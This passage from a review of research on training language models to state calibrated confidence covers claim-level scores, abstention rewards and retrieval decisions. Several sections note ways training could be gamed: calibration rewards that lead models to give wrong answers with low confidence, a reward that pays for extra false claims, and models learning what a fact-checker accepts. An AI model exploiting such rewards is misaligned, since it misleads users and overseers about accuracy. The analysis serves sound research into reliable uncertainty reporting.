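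MMBoundary's advantage over SaySelf was also smaller with Qwen2-VL, another 7-billion-parameter model. On A-OKVQA, MECE was 0.348 for MMBoundary and 0.381 for SaySelf, a gap of 0.033, compared with 0.080 for LLaVA-NEXT. The LLaVA-NEXT gap is itself uncertain, because an appendix gives MMBoundary's MECE with that model as 0.324 rather than 0.304.

He and colleagues argue that expressing doubt helps the model correct itself before it goes further. The higher accuracy is consistent with this, but the knowledge reward also trains the reasoning directly. Without that reward, accuracy was 80.2%, still above RCE's 78.8%, so the reward doesn't explain the whole improvement. He and colleagues don't report how often the model changed course after expressing doubt, which would be the most direct evidence.

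### Several questions in one prompt

Some prompts already divide a response into parts. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *MAC-Tuning*, combined three questions in each prompt and trained Llama 3 8B to mark each answer separately:

1. The model answers the three questions.
2. A program compares each answer with the key and assigns "I am sure" if it is correct and "I am unsure" if it isn't.
3. A first round of fine-tuning teaches the model the answers.
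4. A second round shows it questions with answers and teaches it the three confidence labels.

This is close to R-Tuning, but with one label per question instead of one for the whole response. Huang and colleagues compared it with a version that learns answers and labels in a single round. In the last two datasets in the table, the questions in a prompt build on one another.

| Dataset | Average precision: one round / two rounds | ECE: one round / two rounds |
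|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a text | 67.4 / 69.8 | 0.170 / 0.073 |
| ParaRel, facts | 73.0 / 76.1 | 0.653 / 0.036 |
| GSM, word problems | 75.1 / 79.9 | 0.448 / 0.032 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 58.5 / 63.1 | 0.183 / 0.125 |
| MTI-Bench, linked tasks | 38.3 / 64.0 | 0.337 / 0.134 |
| SQA, linked questions about a table | 49.2 / 65.0 | 0.317 / 0.146 |

Separating the rounds raised average precision by 2 to 5 points on unrelated questions but by 16 and 26 points on linked ones. The larger gain on linked questions is encouraging because one wrong answer there can cause another. But Huang and colleagues don't test whether the model becomes less confident in later answers when an earlier one is doubtful.

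On the word problems, the improvement over the original model was also mostly in calibration. ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.032, while average precision rose only from 79.3 to 79.9. The reported accuracy gains also call for caution, because Huang and colleagues count only the questions whose answers the model marks as sure. A model can improve this figure by marking more of its wrong answers as unsure.

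One of their failures involves a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. The model has to work out how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. It correctly calculates that recovering the cost takes 12 years, then answers 12 instead of 13 and labels that answer as sure. Only the last inference is wrong, but the label covers the whole solution, so it cannot show where the error is.

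### Right answers with wrong evidence

An early error doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951, but the answer is still Kurosawa because Tarantino's came in 1994. Earlier work found correct answers with faulty evidence in 31% of cases on the dataset used in the paper.

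Their method has the model write its evidence as triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kurosawa, first Academy Award, 1980). The best version samples ten responses and keeps the most common set of triplets. Each triplet's confidence is the share of samples that contain it. The lowest of these scores is the confidence in the evidence as a whole, because one false triplet makes the evidence wrong.

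Ishii and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Japanese questions that require two or three facts. The table shows the AUROC for detecting correct answers with wrong evidence. "Sampled" scores come from agreement among sampled responses, and "stated" scores are numbers the model writes.

| Model | Answer, sampled | Lowest triplet, sampled | Answer, stated | Whole chain, stated | Lowest triplet, stated |
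|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

With sampling, triplet scores were clearly better than answer scores. With stated confidence, the advantage shrank to between 0.01 and 0.07. The study's main comparison between triplets and whole chains uses sampled scores for triplets but stated scores for chains, so it overstates the benefit of scoring smaller units. For Phi-4, the difference is 0.30 in that comparison but only 0.09 when both scores are stated.

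Sampling still misses errors that recur in every response. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triplets that had the maximum confidence. In 49% of them, the model gave a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871, and in 38% it confused similar names or things of the same kind.

### Does confidence in a step predict the answer?

The formula for the drum also applies to Kurosawa's award. Raising r, the probability that a step is right, by 0.1 raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.1 × (a − b), which is 0.09 for the drum. For Kurosawa, a and b are nearly equal because most wrong years before 1994 give the same answer. Confidence in the year is therefore almost no help in judging whether the answer is correct, though it is still useful to someone who wants to quote the year.

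Scoring each reasoning step separately can help when the answer depends on those steps. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) found that, on two benchmarks, step scores generally detected errors better than one overall score. The relative gain in AUROC was up to 15%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69.

*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) scores an answer by the least certain number in its calculation. With ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.5 on 24.4% of its wrong answers and 20.1% of its correct ones, so high-scoring answers were slightly less likely to be correct than the rest. After training that included a reward based on these scores, it scored above 0.5 on 15.3% of wrong answers and 32.1% of correct ones. The two models were also trained on different reasoning examples, so the reward may not explain the whole change.

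A model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites work in which cutting off the reasoning halfway often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. It also cites evidence that models can still reach correct answers when their reasoning is disturbed, though disturbances near the start do more damage than later ones.

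*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that agreement among five samples at the first step only weakly predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.547. Token probabilities became worse calibrated as the reasoning went on. But the study judged every step by whether the final answer was correct, so a true first step followed by a later mistake counted as a failure. The results therefore show how well these scores predict the final answer, but not whether they identify false steps.

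The case against relying on early confidence is strongest for agents, which take many actions to complete a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on difficult questions that they answered mostly by searching the web. The models stated their confidence at every step. This confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the last step.

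The main reason seems to be that agents abandon their early ideas. On one benchmark, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Confidence stated before the last change had almost no correlation with success, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% as it found and confirmed the right man. Taking the lowest score, as Ishii and colleagues do, would give this successful run 55%. The rule works for evidence triplets because they are all supposed to support the answer, but a run can include abandoned searches that the answer doesn't depend on. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then restarting if its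 final confidence was low, was more effective than interrupting it partway through.

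## Can training be moved from the whole answer to its claims?

Training a model to give one score per answer takes one correctness mark per answer, which an answer key can supply for short questions. No key covers everything a model might write in a biography of Elna Torvik. To train claim scores, developers need many more marks, usually from an automatic fact-checker. They also have to make each mark affect the right score, which is hard because reinforcement learning normally applies a single reward to every token in a response. That reward would make a good score for Torvik's birthplace and a bad one for her birth year both more likely or both less likely.

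### Putting the doubt into the text

An early method avoided the fact-checker by testing what a reader could learn from the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs about a topic. Another language model merges them into one, adding phrases such as "I am certain that" or "I estimate a 30% chance of" according to how often each claim appeared. Llama learns to write paragraphs like these.
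2. Llama writes a paragraph on the subject of a TriviaQA question. A model standing in for the reader uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer.

Suppose the question is when Torvik was born, and the correct answer is 1881. If the paragraph leads the reader to give 1874 a probability of 0.7 and 1881 a probability of 0.2, the reward is ln 0.2 = −1.61. An even split between the two years would earn −0.69, so the reward depends on how the text presents this claim. But each paragraph is scored on only one question, so nothing tests what it says about her birthplace.

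On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers of these paragraphs gave much better calibrated answers than readers of text by a model trained only for accuracy, and they were right at least as often. The calibration also carried over to claims in biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on.

The biographies were also more accurate, which surprised Band and colleagues. They attribute this to the model making less precise claims. In their example, a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for accuracy gives six dates or decades, while the linguistically calibrated model gives none. The calibrated model also puts "75% confidence" on Byrne having been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, so one score again covers two claims.

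Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make claims vaguer on purpose. Their method samples many answers, starts with the most common one, adds others close in meaning, and writes a claim that covers the whole set. If six samples give Torvik's birth year as 1881, three give 1874 and one gives 1879, the result might be "between 1874 and 1881". A set of marked answers determines how many samples the claim must cover to keep the error rate within a chosen limit.

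With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model got more answers right than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions, because it answered less specifically. A rise in accuracy after training may therefore just reflect less specific answers, so it is weak evidence that a model has learned which of its claims are doubtful.

### A score after each sentence

*LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from R-Tuning's) has the model write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. It rates sentences to avoid a separate step that splits the text into claims. A checker compares each sentence with documents about the subject and also scores it from 0 to 10. The method then rescales both scores to between 0 and 1.

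One version uses reinforcement learning. For a sentence with the mark f and the stated confidence c, the main part of the reward is

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

The method averages this over the sentences, rescales it and adds smaller rewards, such as one for being informative. The table applies the formula to the Torvik biography, with a mark of 0 for the birth year and 1 for everything else.

| Scores for the five sentences | Average |
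|---|---|
| 0.2 for the false birth year, 0.9 for the rest | −0.13 |
| 0.8 for all | −0.50 |
| 0.2 for the true birthplace, 0.9 for the rest | −0.85 |

This reward, unlike the whole-response reward in RLCR, changes when the low score moves to the wrong sentence. But its main part depends only on calibration, and Tan and colleagues showed that such rewards can lead models to give wrong answers with low confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that their models' answers stayed as long and as accurate as before, so this doesn't seem to have happened here.

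The other version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other:

1. The model writes a response without scores.
2. GPT-4o marks every sentence.
3. The preferred response is this text with GPT-4o's marks as the confidence scores.
4. The rejected response is the same text with a different, random score after each sentence.

The sentences in the two responses are identical, so the model can learn which response to prefer only from the scores. The pairs are also crude because, when the mark is 10, a score of 9 counts as just as wrong as a score of 0.

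Zhang and colleagues trained the models on subjects that people had asked chatbots about, then tested them on other datasets too. In one test, every method scored the same fixed text, so a model couldn't improve its results by leaving out difficult facts. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on biographies of 183 people. The ECE is a version for graded marks, and the last column is the rank correlation between scores and marks.

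| Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| P(True) | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| LUQ, based on sampling | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised training only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, preference pairs | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

LoVeC's scores were far better calibrated than those of LUQ, the strongest earlier method for long answers, but ranked the sentences only slightly better. LUQ measures agreement among sampled responses and is not trained to match its scores to accuracy. Rescaling LUQ's scores on some sentences marked for accuracy might have closed much of the calibration gap.

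The rise in rank correlation from 0.11 to about 0.65 is more informative, because the model evidently had usable information about its sentences that prompting alone did not bring out. In an additional test, each score depended on the current sentence and not on the scores before it. The sentences concern many different people, so some of the correlation may still come from the model recognising people it knows little about.

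Matching LUQ's ranking is also useful because LoVeC needs only one response. LoVeC took about a twentieth of LUQ's time on 792 prompts with Gemma 2 9B, not counting training. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average, so sampling still detects some errors that the trained scores miss.

### Rewards that mix content with confidence

LoVeC's reinforcement learning uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. *Think Through Uncertainty*, published in April 2026, argues that this is a poor way to teach claim-level confidence. The responses contain different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are true rather than how good the confidence scores are.

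The paper tested a reward that combines accuracy with the Brier score. If y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = Σ [y + 1 − (y − q)² − 0.6]

Suppose one biography of Torvik makes five true claims and gives each a confidence of 0.6. Its total reward is 5 × 1.24 = 6.2. Another makes three true claims with a confidence of 1 and two false claims with a confidence of 0. Its confidence scores are perfect, but its total reward is only 3 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.0. Training would therefore reinforce everything in the first biography, including its uninformative confidence scores.

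As training makes more of the claims true, giving high confidence also becomes an easy way to earn reward. With the combined reward, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Giving false claims more weight in the Brier term only partly corrected this.

The paper's own method is CURE. The model reasons about the question and writes a list of claims, each with a confidence score. Training has three stages:

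1. *Form.* The model learns the format from examples, with scores corrected by another model according to a fact-checker's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
2. *Confidence.* As in LoVeC, DPO compares responses with the same claims but different scores. The preferred response also has corrected reasoning about what is uncertain.
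3. *Accuracy.* GRPO rewards true claims, but the reward affects only the tokens of the claims. The reasoning about confidence and the scores themselves receive no reward.

The last stage resembles CoCA, which also rewards different parts of a response separately. The table compares the approaches for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Each approach directly follows the first stage, except in the last row.

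| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Combined reward, false claims weighted more | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Confidence only, with GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Confidence only, with DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| All stages of CURE | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

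The combined reward was nearly as accurate as CURE and had a slightly better Brier score, so the case against it rests almost entirely on AUROC. A constant score equal to CURE's accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.13, so CURE's scores are useful for ranking claims but not as literal probabilities.

The combined reward also has a flaw unrelated to noise. An honestly scored claim with probability p of being true earns 0.4 + p² on average, so every extra claim raises the reward, even one that is false and honestly scored as false. Accuracy still rose, so training doesn't seem to have exploited this flaw much, but a combined reward without it might have done better in the comparison.

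LoVeC is another reason not to generalise. Its GRPO version also compared responses with different text, yet it did about as well as the DPO version and much better than supervised training. LoVeC's main reward depends on how well confidence matches correctness, with no separate reward for true sentences, but this doesn't explain the difference by itself, because CURE's confidence-only GRPO failed to raise AUROC. On this evidence, the noise is an obstacle that GRPO can sometimes overcome.

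### Mixed results on biographies

CURE raised AUROC on FactBench from the original model's 0.541 to 0.667. On LongFact, it raised accuracy from 74.5% to 90.2% and AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669. The original model's confidence scores came from its token probabilities, whereas CURE has the model write its confidence as a number.

On biographies, accuracy rose but the confidence scores got worse:

| Training so far | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
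|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Examples of the format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Reinforcement learning for form | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

According to the paper, the original model looks well calibrated here because it is often wrong and gives uniformly low scores. This may explain the low ECE, but uniform scores would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691. Its token probabilities ranked claims slightly better than the confidence numbers the model learned to give through CURE's three-stage training.

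Most of the damage happened at the start, when the model switched from token probabilities to written numbers. The confidence stage then reversed most of it. CURE raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC on biographies from 0.513 to 0.672. CURE seems to help most when the original scores are nearly useless.

The confidence stage also raised accuracy on biographies by 15.5 percentage points, even though both responses in each pair made the same claims. The paper attributes this gain to the model's better awareness of uncertainty. The preferred responses contain better reasoning about uncertainty, so the model may have learned to notice doubtful claims while reasoning and leave them out.

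### Learning to leave claims out

CURE's final stage directly encourages the model to leave out doubtful claims. A true claim scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. If the model gives Torvik's birth year a 20% chance of being right, including it lowers the expected score by 0.4. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 1.0 would reduce the score for a true claim to zero, and in the paper's tests this setting made the model too cautious.

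AUROC can also fall when a model leaves out weak claims, even if it judges its claims as accurately as before. Suppose a model writes three equally large groups of claims, with a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 chance of being true, and scores each claim with its correct probability. Training then teaches it to drop the weakest group.

| Claims the model writes | Share true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 53% | 0.81 |
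| Only the two stronger groups | 70% | 0.74 |

The model has the same information about its claims as before, but the errors that were easiest to detect are gone. This could explain why CURE's AUROC fell slightly in the last stage, from 0.688 to 0.676. The earlier drop from 0.691 to 0.620 probably has another cause, since it came when written numbers replaced token probabilities.

CURE doesn't improve accuracy just by saying less. On FactRBench, which measures coverage against a list of facts a good answer should include, it offered better combinations of accuracy and coverage than the original model. A user can also raise the confidence threshold afterwards to get fewer but more reliable claims.

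Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, make omission the purpose of the training. Their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, lets a model consider doubtful facts while reasoning but teaches it to keep them out of the answer:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. The fact-checker VeriScore searches for evidence for the claims in each reasoning step. The step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
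3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, without adding information.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. A larger trained model can then guide a smaller one through further training.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. If the Torvik biography were rewritten the same way, the birth year would disappear or become vaguer. The text would be more accurate, but the reader wouldn't necessarily see that the model had considered 1874, because the labels appear in the reasoning, not the answer.

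Luo and colleagues measured a combination of accuracy and coverage on five benchmarks. They also trained models with only one half of the method. The averages below are out of 100.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| Rewritten answers, no labels | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Labels, original answers | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Labels and rewritten answers | 71.8 | 73.1 |

Imitating more cautious answers, without any reliability labels, produced about 60% of the improvement for Llama and 40% for Qwen. The labels accounted for the rest. The largest gain on a single benchmark was about 13 points, for Llama on biographies. Training models to refuse difficult questions reduced the average to 24.2 for Llama and 44.2 for Qwen.

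The labels influence what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. This doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because the experiment would have the same result if some of them were wrong. The labels did, however, match the checker's verdicts better than the original model's judgements.

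Answers from the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, which helped cut generation time by 21% to 37%. The coverage measure may miss some of the information users lose, because it stops rising once an answer contains the expected number of true claims. An answer with twice that number could lose half its true claims without a penalty. A short answer may be what the user wants, but somebody who asked for everything known about Torvik would be worse off.

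### Claim scores from the final answer alone

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained confidence scores for individual claims without any claim labels. In behavioural calibration, a model should answer only if its chance of being right meets a threshold set by the user. Their claim-level version highlights doubtful claims instead of deleting them, because later steps of a mathematical solution depend on earlier ones.

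Wu and colleagues first tried stating the threshold in the prompt and penalising wrong answers according to it. The refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when any answer was worth trying. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites this failure and proposes another way to train models to follow a stated threshold. Wu and colleagues instead had the model state a confidence for each claim, combined these scores into one for the solution, and applied the RLCR reward, checking only the final answer for correctness.

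The researchers compared two ways to combine the step scores into a score for the whole solution, taking their product or their minimum. If a wrong solution has ten steps with a confidence of 0.8 each, the product is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. This is suitably low for the solution, but every step still looks fairly safe. The minimum is 0.8, which results in a large penalty, so the model has to give at least one step a much lower score to reduce it.

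Neither the minimum nor the product identifies the faulty step, because both stay the same if the low score moves from that step to a sound one. Information about the error's location has to come from comparing many solutions, as when a classifier learns from group labels. The product also treats errors as independent, although Wu and colleagues found that wrong solutions often contain several errors. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* lists confidence in claims that depend on each other as an open problem.

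Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics, and GPT-5 marked the claims in its solutions to 100 very difficult problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) is smoothed, so it doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

| Model | Share of claims correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.617 |
| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.741 |
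| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.251 | 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.719 |

The minimum worked better for ranking claims, and the small model ranked them better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The share of correct claims fell slightly, so the better ranking doesn't come from writing safer claims. But giving every claim a confidence of 0.537 would have produced a Brier score of 0.249, about the same as the best trained version. The trained scores rank claims fairly well but are still much too high or too low as probabilities.

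The AUROC of 0.788 may also reflect the model's ability to judge whole solutions more than individual claims. The same model ranked whole solutions with an AUROC of 0.863, and wrong solutions tend to contain several errors. A model that gave every claim in a failed solution a low score would rank the pooled claims well, even if its scores didn't identify which step went wrong.

Another problem is that the model chooses how large each claim is. In Wu and colleagues' sample solution, the first "claim" contains the entire derivation, from the equation of a curve to the answer. The second is mostly a statement that the first is correct. Scores for claims like these hardly differ from a single score for the whole solution.

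Wu and colleagues also examined a critic, a separate network that predicts during training whether the solution will succeed. Its predictions gave the best-calibrated scores for whole solutions on these problems. Within a solution, however, the predicted chance of success fell when the model found a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. The critic is trained to predict final success, so it isn't specifically trained to mark the faulty step.

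### What a model learns from a fact-checker

LoVeC, CURE and Calibration-Aware Generation all depend on automatic marks, so checking errors become part of what the model learns. Random errors are the easier kind to live with. Suppose a checker gives the wrong mark to a share e of all claims. Under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence for a claim with probability p of being true is then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

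With e = 0.1, the best score is 0.86 for a claim with a 0.95 probability and 0.26 for one with a 0.2 probability. The scores move closer to 0.5 but keep their order, so a user could still pick out the weakest claims.

Systematic errors are harder to detect because studies often use the same checker for training and testing. CURE and Calibration-Aware Generation use VeriScore for both, and LoVeC's preference pairs and test marks both come from GPT-4o. A model could improve its results by learning what the checker tends to accept.

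Some results suggest that the models learn more than this. LoVeC did only slightly worse when a frozen copy of the original model made the preference pairs instead of GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o still graded the test. The copy had documents to check against, so it wasn't relying only on what it had learned in training. Calibration-Aware Generation also improved results on PopQA and GPQA, two question-answering tests with answer keys, but these tests don't show whether its labels pick out the right claims in a long answer.

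How a method treats missing evidence matters most for obscure subjects. CURE's corrected scores are around 0.5 for inconclusive claims and near 0 for unsupported ones. In Calibration-Aware Generation, a claim without support counts against its reasoning step just as a false one does. If Torvik did edit a local journal but no search result mentions it, the model learns to leave the journal out, even if it was right every time.

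## When is a whole-response score enough?

Training claim scores requires a fact-checker, and many methods need dozens of extra model calls to produce them. Users can often avoid this effort. If someone asks only for Elna Torvik's birth year, the response contains one claim, so the response's score is also the claim's score.

For a longer response, one score is enough if the reader would make the same decision whichever claim was doubtful. An editor deciding whether to print Torvik's biography or send it to an expert would do the same thing whether the doubt was about her birth year or her birthplace. A reader with time to look up only one fact needs to know which fact is doubtful, which a single score doesn't show.

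### Accepting and rejecting whole answers

In selective prediction, the threshold determines the *coverage*, the share of answers that the user accepts. Suppose a model answers 100 one-fact questions and gives 40 answers a score of 0.95, 30 a score of 0.8, 20 a score of 0.6 and 10 a score of 0.3. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 38, 24, 12 and 3 of these answers are correct, respectively. The last column assumes that an expert charges $1 to check and correct an answer, and that each wrong answer the user accepts costs $10.

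| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Correct answers held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23% | 0 | $230 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 18% | 3 | $170 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 11% | 15 | $110 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 5% | 39 | $80 |

A threshold of 0.9 is the cheapest option, and checking every answer would cost $100. Because the scores are calibrated, the user can work out this threshold in advance. If a wrong answer costs $10, accepting an answer with score s costs $10 × (1 − s) on average, which is less than the $1 check only if s is above 0.9.

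A constant score of 0.77 would leave the user only two options: accept everything for $230 or check everything for $100.

### Deciding before the model answers

Some decisions come before there is an answer to score. A system might fetch documents for a question the model can't answer alone, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or pass the question to a larger model. Chen and colleagues presented a method for this, Internal Confidence, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Like P(IK), it estimates whether the model can answer a question before it writes anything, but it needs no training:

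1. A prompt asks the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately.
2. A program reads the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the last few tokens of the prompt. It does this at every layer, meaning every successive stage of the model's processing.
3. It averages these readings, giving most weight to the last layer and the last token. The weight is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the end in layers or tokens.

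Under this formula, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the one before it about 27%. Tokens are weighted the same way, so the reading from the last layer at the last token makes up roughly half of the score.

Chen and colleagues tested it on trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). The table compares it, on Qwen2.5-14B, with methods that score a finished answer. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

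| Method | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, science | AUROC, word problems | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Perplexity | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 | 5.6–12.9 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 | 2.5–25.1 |
| P(True) | 0.652 | 0.604 | 0.652 | 22.1–22.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.600 | 132.8–151.8 |

Internal Confidence is very fast and ranks questions better than P(True), but the product of token probabilities beats it on all three datasets. The paper calls Internal Confidence's result on word problems the best, although its table shows a higher AUROC for the product.

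The speed comparison is also rough. Perplexity and the product both need one answer and its token probabilities, yet the reported times on word problems are 9.8 seconds for perplexity and 25.1 seconds for the product. Most of that time presumably goes into writing the answer, which the user may want anyway. Internal Confidence saves time mainly when a low score stops the model from writing an answer that nobody would use.

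Its scores aren't reliable as literal probabilities. The paper claims consistently lower calibration error (ECE) than other question-level methods, but for the smallest model, Phi-3, the average ECE was 0.127, compared with 0.075 for a single reading at the last layer and token. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, the method's AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.556. Anyone using the method should therefore choose the threshold by testing it on similar questions.

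Chen and colleagues used the score to decide when Phi-3 should consult documents and when it should pass a trivia question to Llama, a larger model. They report that some thresholds reduced the use of documents or Llama without lowering accuracy.

The savings can be small, however. In *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on Llama 3 8B's internal states to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Their system skips retrieval when this confidence is above a threshold. The table shows results on Natural Questions, with either one or three passages in the prompt.

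| Threshold | Questions that triggered retrieval | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 100% | 62.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.98 | 92.9% | 61.7% | 67.8% |
| 0.95 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 66.1% |

Skipping about a sixth of the retrievals lowered accuracy by less than one point. The higher threshold raised accuracy by 0.9 points with three passages and lowered it by 0.9 with one, so these differences may be noise. Jin and colleagues highlight a 5.6-point gain in accuracy alongside a 7.1% reduction in retrieval, but 4.7 of those points came from retraining the model that ranks the passages.

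### Answering from retrieved documents

Once a system has fetched documents, the model still has to decide whether they support an answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, a different team from those behind R-Tuning and LoVeC, used confidence to train this decision. The model receives a question and five Wikipedia passages, and replies with a few words or "I don't know". During training, it produces 32 responses to each question. An answer earns

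R = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −1.5 and −1. The model can't profit from a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence, because even the best wrong answer earns less than any "I don't know".

The reward for "I don't know" depends on how many of the other responses to the same question are right and how many are wrong. A program uses these counts to calculate the probability r that the model's accuracy on the question is below one half, assuming beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely. The reward for each abstention is 0.5 × (2r − 1). Suppose 28 responses to a question about Torvik's birth year are "I don't know", three give a wrong year and one gives the right year. Then r is 0.81 and the reward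 for each abstention is 0.31. With three right answers and one wrong, the reward would be −0.31.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with TruthRL, an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They report the accuracy of the answers given and the overall share of questions without a wrong answer. From these, one can calculate the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. The table is for Llama 3 8B.

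| Dataset | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Natural Questions | CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |
| TriviaQA | TruthRL | 68.3% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| TriviaQA | CalibraRL | 60.9% | 15.0% | 24.1% |
| HotpotQA | TruthRL | 24.5% | 22.7% | 52.8% |
| HotpotQA | CalibraRL | 20.7% | 15.5% | 63.8% |

CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL on all three datasets, but much of this came from answering less often, which also reduced the number of right answers. The drop in wrong answers was larger than the drop in right answers on HotpotQA, smaller on TriviaQA, and about equal on Natural Questions. Averaged over the three datasets, right answers minus wrong answers came to 21.8% of questions for CalibraRL and 21.9% for TruthRL.

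The results for Qwen2.5-7B are stronger evidence that CalibraRL can improve the choice of which questions to answer. Both methods answered about 79% of TriviaQA questions, but CalibraRL got 63.2% of all questions right and 15.4% wrong, while TruthRL got 59.6% right and 19.3% wrong.

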